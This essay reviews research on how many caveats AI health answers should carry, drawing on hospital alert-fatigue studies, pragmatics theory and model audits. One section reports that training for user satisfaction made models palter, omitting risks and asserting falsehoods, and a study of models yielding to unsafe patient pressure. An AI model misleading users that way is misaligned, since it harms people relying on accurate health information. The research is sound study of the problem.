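Much of the evidence on lost attention comes from hospitals. Their prescribing software warns clinicians about drugs that interact, and clinicians can usually override the alert. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The review is a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed.

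Clinicians who override an alert may have read it and correctly decided that it didn't matter, so a high override rate doesn't show that they have stopped reading. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, researchers judged that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Other hospitals may do much worse, since the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues examined.

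When clinicians override alerts, researchers often attribute it to alert fatigue, in which too many alerts lead people to ignore even the important ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews explained how to tell whether fatigue was present. They argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation if clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate. If clinicians override one type more than others, they may be misjudging its importance, or the alert may be poorly designed. Ray and colleagues recommend checking whether appropriate responses fall from an established baseline and stay low.

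Some evidence suggests that attention falls as alerts increase. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts, which could explain both results.

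A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested whether more selective alerts work better. The units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the switch reduced the rate at which staff gave such combinations by 12% after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). This is stronger evidence than a comparison of override rates, because it measures what patients received. However, four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so the trial doesn't isolate the benefit of removing unimportant alerts.

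Grading alerts by severity may also help. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports a comparison of two hospitals using 2004 data. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts where the software graded them, but only 34% where it didn't. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped only 1.0% (517 of 52,146). The wording alone can't explain the gap, because the three levels dealt with different kinds of error and a mandatory alert presumably leaves less room to refuse.

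A person with a sore back sees far fewer warnings in a day than a hospital doctor. But people who use an assistant every day may see caveats in most of its answers, and could learn to skip them before an important one appears, such as a warning about warfarin. They also know less about medicine than a clinician, so they are worse at telling which warnings they can safely ignore.

### Do users act on caveats from AI systems?

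*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people on warnings about using AI for health information. One group saw only a generic disclaimer in the chat window. The others first went through a series of cards describing the risks, some specific to health and some with explanations of how language models work. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45), and the health-specific ones lowered it further.

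The cards did not make participants more confident overall about when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI became more confident than similar people who saw only the disclaimer, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. Relevance theory would predict a difference like this, because a warning has more effect when the reader already has knowledge to combine it with. But participants had to wait five seconds at each card and rate its importance, so they could hardly skip the cards the way they might skip a caveat in an answer.

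Todkar (2026) tested the position of disclaimers in a small exploratory survey, reported in *The Transparency Trap*. Fifty-two people rated short pieces of advice with a disclaimer at the top, in small or bold type at the end, or nowhere. Position had no significant effect on how much they said the disclaimer had influenced them. The measure is doubtful, though, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for a banner at the top. More usefully, one participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

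People may also read a warning, understand it and carry on. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes warning writers that AI tends to distort their text, for example by making their political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the AI's version or preferred it to their own. They may have thought clearer prose was worth some distortion. A user who takes ibuprofen despite a warning may similarly have decided to accept the risk, and the answer has not misled them.

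None of these experiments varied how many specific caveats an answer contained, so they can't show how much each additional caveat reduces attention to the others.

### What readers conclude from a mentioned risk

Both Grice's remark about surplus information and relevance theory's presumption of relevance suggest that readers will look for a reason the assistant mentioned a risk. A healthy user who reads that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys may conclude that this is a realistic danger for them.

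If going without relief costs a reader $10, as assumed earlier, a caveat that needlessly puts off one reader in a hundred costs an average of 10 cents per reader. The warfarin caveat is worth more than that, but a caveat worth only 10 cents would have no net benefit.

A list of caveats can also mislead readers about the risks themselves. If a warning about mild stomach upset comes between two about bleeding, readers may assume that all three risks are about equally serious. They may also assume that the list is complete. An answer with nine caveats looks more thorough than an answer with one, so someone whose condition would have been tenth has more reason to think that ibuprofen is safe for them. Adding caveats can therefore lead readers to expect fuller disclosure, which makes the remaining omissions more misleading.

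Longer answers may also seem more reliable than they are. In one experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 participants saw AI answers with explanations of three lengths and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest, about 9 words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were correct. The probability that they rated a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, where 0.5 is chance.

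The extra words in this experiment mostly gave reasons for the answer, whereas a caveat gives a reason for caution. The same participants were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure". A clear warning can therefore lower confidence even if it makes an answer longer. The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but readers have probably changed less than models since then.

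Vague hedging adds length without saying what could go wrong. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative texts by language models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other people. He distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to evidence or limit it, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. The models' texts had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice as many as either human group. Bakhshi combines these markers with rhetorical devices, such as lists of three parallel phrases, in a measure of how far a text's style exceeds its support:

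divergence = (devices per sentence × performed markers per sentence) ÷ (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

The average score was 0.017 for the models, 0.012 for the non-experts and 0.009 for the experts. Genuine markers have little influence on this score because the 1 in the denominator is several times larger than their average frequency. Increasing them from the models' 0.242 per sentence to the experts' 0.283 would lower a score by only about 3%. The measure also doesn't account for whether a claim is true or useful to the reader. Bakhshi used a language model to identify the markers and did not formally check its reliability against human coders. In relevance theory's terms, his results suggest that model prose demands effort without a matching effect, but he didn't measure effort or effect in readers.

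### Choosing which caveats to keep

An assistant could choose caveats by ranking the candidates, adding them one at a time, and stopping when the next no longer repays its cost given those already in the answer. The accounts differ in how they would rank caveats and when they would stop:

| Account | Which caveat comes first | When to add another |
|---|---|---|
| Grice's maxims | The one the purpose of the exchange most requires | The purpose still requires it, given what the answer already says |
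| Relevance theory | The one with the most effect for the least effort | Its further effect on the reader outweighs the further effort |
| Decision theory | The one with the highest net benefit | Its benefit exceeds its reading time and any harm it does, including to earlier caveats |

Under Grice's maxims, when to stop adding caveats again depends on how one describes the purpose of the conversation. Relevance theory can explain why the tenth caveat may be worth less than the first, since the reader has less patience left and may already have learned the same thing. But it has no unit for deciding when to stop. Decision theory has one, if someone estimates how much attention each caveat takes from the others.

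Suppose an answer contains nine caveats. Appearing alone, the warfarin caveat would be worth 67 cents and the other eight 20 cents each, for a total of $2.27. The assistant is considering a tenth, which would be worth 10 cents alone. Each caveat costs 4 cents to read, and each one after the first makes readers 3 percentage points less likely to heed each caveat in the answer. Each caveat therefore has 76% of its standalone value when there are nine and 73% when there are ten.

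| Effect of adding the caveat, per reader | As the only caveat | As the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Its own benefit | 10 cents | 7.3 cents |
| Reading time | −4 cents | −4 cents |
| Benefit lost from the other nine | None | −6.8 cents |
| Net | +6 cents | −3.5 cents |

The ninth caveat still passes, with a net benefit of about 5 cents, but the tenth fails, so the assistant should stop at nine. Most of the tenth caveat's cost comes from making readers less likely to heed the others. It would pass if each extra caveat reduced attention by less than about 1.9 percentage points. The 3-point reduction used here is an assumption, and the hospital studies can't provide a measured figure to replace it.

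The same assumption gives a very different result for the user who mentions warfarin. The warfarin caveat is worth about $33 to them, so losing 3% of its effect costs $1. A second caveat would have to be worth about $1.07 to be worth including, which rules out all the 20-cent ones. The more an answer's main warning matters to a particular reader, the stronger the case for leaving out minor ones.

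The procedure can also go wrong when caveats overlap. The assistant might first add "If you take any other medicine, ask a pharmacist first" because it covers many interactions. The warfarin caveat then adds less, because some users on warfarin will already have decided to ask. But if the assistant also includes specific warnings about the most dangerous combinations, the general caveat may no longer be useful enough to keep. The assistant should therefore recheck earlier caveats after adding later ones.

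When the assistant stops listing caveats, it can briefly say that the list is incomplete, as the NHS does with its lists of side effects. The note prevents readers from treating every omission as good news, but it also takes time and attention to read, so it makes more sense after several caveats than after one.

The procedure considers one answer at a time, but readers can learn to skip caveats over many conversations. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. Similarly, a needless caveat about a houseplant today may make a user less likely to read one about warfarin next month. An assistant that judges each answer separately would miss this effect, but a developer can allow for it by requiring every caveat to be more valuable before the assistant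 includes it.

### Wording and position

Caveats also take more effort to process when readers can't easily use them. *Nutritional labeling, communication design, and relevance* (Scott, 2023) uses relevance theory to explain why some food labels work better than others. Scott imagines a shopper who believes that high-fat food is unhealthy. When the shopper reads "High in fat", she immediately infers that the product is unhealthy and puts it back. A numerical label might instead give 6.9 g of saturated fat per serving, or 10% of the recommended daily amount. To use this, she has to remember what she has eaten and predict what else she will eat that day.

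In one experiment that Scott describes, participants had to identify products high in sodium. They were right about 95% of the time with each type of label: warnings, numbers and traffic-light colours. They were fastest with warnings and slowest with numbers. This supports her claim about effort, though here the extra effort didn't make people less accurate. Shoppers in a hurry might ignore the numbers.

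A label's effect also depends on what shoppers already know. In the year Chile introduced warning labels, they substantially reduced purchases of labelled breakfast cereals but had no effect on purchases of cookies and chocolate. Scott's explanation is that people already knew chocolate was full of sugar, whereas many thought cereal was healthy. This fits relevance theory, but people may also care less about health when they buy chocolate. The Chilean labels also appear only on products above a set limit, so shoppers who recognise the black octagon can avoid a product without reading the words. They couldn't do this if every product had one.

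Reassuring details can weaken a warning beside them. Another study in Scott's article compared coloured labels with black-and-white ones. For some products that were high in one nutrient and low in another, people judged them healthier when the label marked the low level in green rather than white. An assistant that follows the warfarin caveat with "most people have no problems" might weaken the caveat in the same way.

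Relevance theory also suggests putting a serious caveat before the dose, because readers may stop reading once they have a drug's name and dose. Todkar found no significant effect of position, but his disclaimers were generic, so readers would have learned little from noticing one, wherever it appeared.

An assistant can also combine conditions that call for the same action: "If you take a blood thinner, have kidney disease or have had a stomach ulcer, ask a pharmacist first." This sentence is one word longer than the original warfarin caveat and covers two more conditions. But it doesn't explain the danger, and the user has to ask the pharmacist for an alternative, so the original is still better for a user who has mentioned warfarin.

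## Do AI answers contain the caveats that matter?

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in under 1% of 2025 models' answers to medical questions. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026), which also tested models from 2025, found advice to consult a medical professional in 97% of answers. These findings can both be true because Sharma and colleagues did not count such advice as a disclaimer. Neither study looked for specific caveats such as the one about warfarin.

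### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Early in 2025, Sharma and colleagues sent 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released since 2022. They based the questions on what patients search for online. They counted an answer as containing a disclaimer only if it said explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

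The share of text answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the choice of models may explain part of the decline. Rates also differed between developers. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. By 2025 the rates were 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and zero for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3.

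For images, Sharma and colleagues asked questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for individual models don't support the second number:

| Model | Year | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta | 2023 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
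| Grok 3 | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The simple averages for disclaimers on images are about 20% for 2023 and 10% for 2025, a drop of about half. In these figures, nearly all the 2025 disclaimers came from Gemini.

Disclaimers were more common for images that showed something dangerous. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, included one for 52% of the most suspicious mammograms. Text answers did not follow this pattern. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, such as taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

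Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers dangerous and want one in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Their best argument is that users may mistake a fluent answer for one a clinician has checked. But under both Grice's account and relevance theory, a user on warfarin loses little when an answer omits "I am not a doctor".

Sharma and colleagues also found that models that interpreted images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (*r* = −0.64). A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes to warn people about, but its missing caveats are more misleading, because users have more reason to assume that it would detect any danger.

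### Advice to see a professional

Reis's team took 227 real patient queries from online consultation sites and sent them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. A doctor and a psychologist had classified 77 queries as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. GPT-4o then rated all 908 answers on a five-point scale:

1. No disclaimer or advice to see a professional
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor"
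3. Advice to see a professional if symptoms persist, worsen or change
4. Advice to see a professional
5. Advice to do so urgently

Ratings rose with urgency for all four models. For GPT-4o, Claude and Grok, 88% to 89% of answers reached level 4 or 5, compared with 74% for DeepSeek. All but four of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries reached level 4 or 5, but so did about 82% of answers to the less urgent queries. Someone who gets such advice for almost any question learns little from it about their own case.

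Urgency (how soon symptoms need attention) also differs from stakes. A sore back is rarely urgent, but advice to see a doctor if the pain continues doesn't stop a user on warfarin from taking ibuprofen tonight.

Reis and his co-authors recorded only the highest level that an answer reached on the scale, so an answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counted only as a referral. They also did not assess whether the medical advice was accurate.

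### Specific caveats in newer models

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They wrote 19 mental health cases, each in three versions, as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. An AI judge found that 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. The 85% may be too high, because human coders found such advice in only 74% of a sample in which the judge found it in 85%.

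Some answers still included disclaimers, but how often depended heavily on the model. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included one, and Grok 4.6 added one to about 40% of its answers to patients and caregivers.

Flathers and colleagues also searched for some specific caveats. Benzodiazepines are sedatives that can cause dependence. Of the 541 answers that mentioned one as a treatment for generalised anxiety, 539 warned of dependence, limited how long to take it, or said it was not a first choice. This suggests that models can be very consistent about a well-known caveat. But an answer counted even if it only called the drug a second choice and didn't mention dependence, and the search did not cover warnings about combining the drug with alcohol or other medicines.

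Models volunteered different information to clinicians and patients. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medication, models recommended it in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of answers to patients. When asked only what they would recommend, they mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians but 18% of answers to patients. The models evidently had the information but seldom gave it to patients who didn't ask about medication.

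This omission is less serious than leaving out a danger. As Benz argued about the shopping centre, mentioning one good option doesn't imply that there are no others. But a patient who reads only about therapy may conclude that no medicine exists and never ask a doctor about one.

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) gave 22 models 47 questions about women's health and scored the answers against 23 criteria. Models passed the criterion for recognising urgency in 88.7% to 100% of answers. For contraindications, which are conditions that make a treatment unsafe for someone, the rate ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%. A model can therefore be good at sending people to a doctor and still often omit the reason a treatment is wrong for them.

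The scores are noisy. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from the developer of the two top-ranked models, although it did not see which model had written an answer. It and a second judge, GPT-5.4, agreed only 51.6% of the time on whether an answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect, but they ranked the models very similarly. The prompt told the models to respond as a specialist physician, an instruction most users would not give.

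The scoring in *WHBench* resembles Grice's first maxim of Quantity but has no equivalent of the second. It deducts points for missing information, but none of its criteria rewards brevity. The clinicians who wrote the reference answers used 94 words on average, while Maurya and colleagues put typical model answers at 200 to 500 words. A model could raise its score by adding every possible warning, even if readers then overlooked the important ones.

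An answer can also include a caveat and still fail to protect the reader. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests whether models give in when patients press them to agree with unsafe ideas. Many of the unsafe answers mentioned a risk or recommended professional care, then gave the patient a way to go ahead anyway, such as advice on dosing or monitoring. Suppose an answer said "Ibuprofen can cause bleeding with warfarin, so start with one tablet." Most tallies would count it as having a caveat, but a reader would reasonably take it as permission to combine the two drugs.

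### Training that rewards omission

Developers often use human feedback to train models to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this training affects a model's regard for the truth. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. One form they measured is paltering, or using true statements to mislead. In an example from GPT-4o-mini, an assistant says that a fund has historically had strong returns but leaves out its high risks.

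Liang and colleagues ran their main experiment in a simulated shop, where an assistant had information on some or all of the features of three products and the buyer could see only the prices. They compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. After the training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, and paltering rose by 57.8%. In a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, paltering rose by 7.9%.

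They then estimated how much each kind of misleading language harmed buyers' choices, using the model

*Y* = β₀ + β_E *E* + β_W *W* + β_P *P* + β_U *U* + ε

*Y* is how well the buyer's choice turned out. The variables *E*, *W*, *P* and *U* record whether the answer contained empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", paltering or unverified claims, and ε is the remaining variation. Each β is the change in *Y* associated with one kind of language when the others stay the same. For paltering, β went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 afterwards, making it the most harmful of the four. For unverified claims, β hardly changed (−0.58 to −0.53).

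The training made the models assert more falsehoods as well as omit more. When the cheapest product lacked a feature the buyer wanted, one model claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. Liang and colleagues found that the models had become less likely to report the facts, though not much more confused about them.

Relevance theory suggests why this kind of training might favour omissions. Someone who rates an answer immediately can judge only how relevant it seems. An omission that misleads the user will probably also mislead a rater who knows no more than the user. A pharmacist rating the ibuprofen answer might mark it down for leaving out the interaction with warfarin, but a rater who has never heard of that interaction might prefer the answer because it is short and reassuring.

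In another experiment, Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, like the salesman whose manager doesn't want him to mention recalls. GPT-4o-mini's paltering increased by 9.7%.

These results may not apply to current models. The training experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and rewarded immediate satisfaction, while developers may train larger models with other goals as well. Human raters also disagreed about which answers were misleading. Their Krippendorff's α was 0.03 to 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge that labelled the answers matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time.

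### Grice's maxims as a checklist

Some researchers now use Grice's maxims to evaluate AI answers automatically. In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of answers and asked it to judge which was better. It used the maxims that Miehling and colleagues had adapted for AI, which include both maxims of Quantity. GPT-4o succeeded only if it chose the answer that the dataset marked as preferred, whichever order the two answers were shown in.

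GPT-4o was less accurate at picking the better answer when it used only the maxims (49.8% to 69.9% across the four main test sets) than when it was simply asked to pick (55.7% to 75.8%). Ramnath and colleagues had more success using the maxims to break ties left by another method, which classified what each turn in the conversation was doing, such as asking a question or giving thanks. This raised that method's accuracy by two to four percentage points.

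The gain is less impressive than it looks because ties counted as failures, so breaking a tie could never lower the score, even when the result was wrong. On one test set, applying the maxims broke ties in 6.8% of cases (2.8% correctly and 4.0% wrongly). On the other three sets, it broke more ties correctly than wrongly.

A bigger problem for measuring disclosure is that the judge is scored on how often it agrees with existing preferences. If the people or models that supplied those preferences rated answers higher when they were reassuring because they left out caveats, a judge that scored well would rate those answers higher too.

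Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, used AI judges to check answers to 376,000 Reddit questions against Grice's four categories. The Quantity label is a single yes or no on whether an answer is adequately informative "without unnecessary details or omissions", so a violation could mean too much information or too little. They found that the answering models tended to be wordy. Two people who checked a sample agreed with the Quantity labels 71% and 82% of the time, and with the Relation labels only 51% and 73%.

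Pawar and colleagues did not set out to check facts, and their judges saw only the question and the answer. Such judges can notice a missing dose if the user asked for one, but they can notice a missing warfarin warning only if they know about the interaction and realise that it matters here.

### Giving models a theory to follow

*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested models on 520 multiple-choice questions about what speakers meant, using prompts that included a short summary of either Grice's theory or relevance theory. In one question, Samantha calls her fiancé innocent, and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The correct answer is that he thinks she is wrong.

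The summary of Grice's theory improved on both a plain prompt and a request to think step by step for every model tested, by up to 9.6 percentage points. The summary of relevance theory helped every model but one. The Grice summary did better on most models, and where the relevance theory summary did better, the difference was minimal. Sato and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean Grice's theory is more valid, because the models' training data may have contained more about it.

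They also tried unrelated theories and invented ones, including "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", according to which meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers stand. None of these did better than full summaries of the real theories. But when the prompt gave only a theory's name, Distance Primacy Pragmatics often did better than the real theories. A name may therefore help for reasons unrelated to what the theory claims.

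The experiment tests models as listeners, which choose among a few possible meanings of something a speaker has already said. A model deciding what to disclose is the speaker, and it has to do so without a list of facts to choose from. The father's sarcasm also signals a further meaning, but readers get no such signal when an answer silently leaves something out.

Skill at interpretation could still help a model check a draft. For example, the model could predict what someone on a blood thinner would conclude from the answer, then correct any dangerous mistake. Sato and colleagues did not test this, and a model that interprets well might not check the draft for that reader.

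### A direct test of what readers assume

Researchers could measure the disclosure baseline by testing what people infer when an AI answer doesn't mention a risk. Participants would imagine taking one medicine and estimate the chance that taking a second with it would be dangerous. They would then read an AI answer that recommends the second medicine without mentioning the first, and estimate the chance again. Both medicines would be invented so that participants couldn't rely on what they already know.

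Let *p* be the first estimate and *p′* the second. Let *d* be the probability that the answer would have mentioned the danger if there were one. If the assistant never warns of a danger that doesn't exist, someone who reasons consistently will have

*p′* = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), and so *d* = (*p* − *p′*) / (*p*(1 − *p′*)).

Suppose a participant's estimate falls from 20% to 5%. Then *d* = 0.15 / (0.20 × 0.95), or about 79%. This participant expects the assistant to know about such a danger and mention it about four times out of five. A participant whose *d* is close to zero has inferred almost nothing from the silence.

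To compare the theories, the experimenters could vary what the user asks and which fact the answer leaves out:

| Question | Fact left out | Would Grice's maxims require it? | Would it add relevance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can I safely take? | Dangerous interaction | Yes | Yes |
| How do I spell this medicine's name? | Dangerous interaction | No, if the purpose is only spelling | Yes |
| What are all the ingredients? | Harmless colouring | Yes | Very little |
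| What is the dose? | Harmless colouring | No | Very little |

The spelling question shows the difference between the theories most clearly, if the assistant knows which medicine the user already takes. A Gricean could object that people ask how to spell a medicine's name because they plan to buy it, so their purpose includes using it safely. A relevance theorist could say that someone who asks for every ingredient must have a use for knowing about the colouring.

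To prevent such post hoc explanations, the experimenters should ask a second group to rate how far the purpose of each question requires the missing fact. A third group would rate how useful the fact would be and how much effort it would take to read. The experimenters could then test which ratings better predict *d*. They should also vary the harm, from an hour of hiccups to serious bleeding, since neither theory has a clear rule for stakes.

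The experimenters would give AI models the same questions and a fact sheet on the invented medicines. As in the study by Flathers and colleagues, the user could be a patient or a clinician. The experimenters would count how often the models volunteered the warning. They would then ask a follow-up question about the interaction to check that the models could use the sheet.

If the assistant disclosed a caveat that applied only half the time, the participant who started at 20% should have lowered the estimate to about 11%, not 5%. The gap would show how much this participant overestimated what the assistant discloses. It wouldn't settle whether the participant was entitled to expect more, because people can expect too much or too little of an assistant.

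Adding "I am not a doctor" to half of the answers would also test whether losing generic disclaimers matters. If *d* stayed near 79%, the disclaimer would have done little to stop people from relying on silence. If *d* fell sharply, Sharma and colleagues would have a stronger case for restoring disclaimers.
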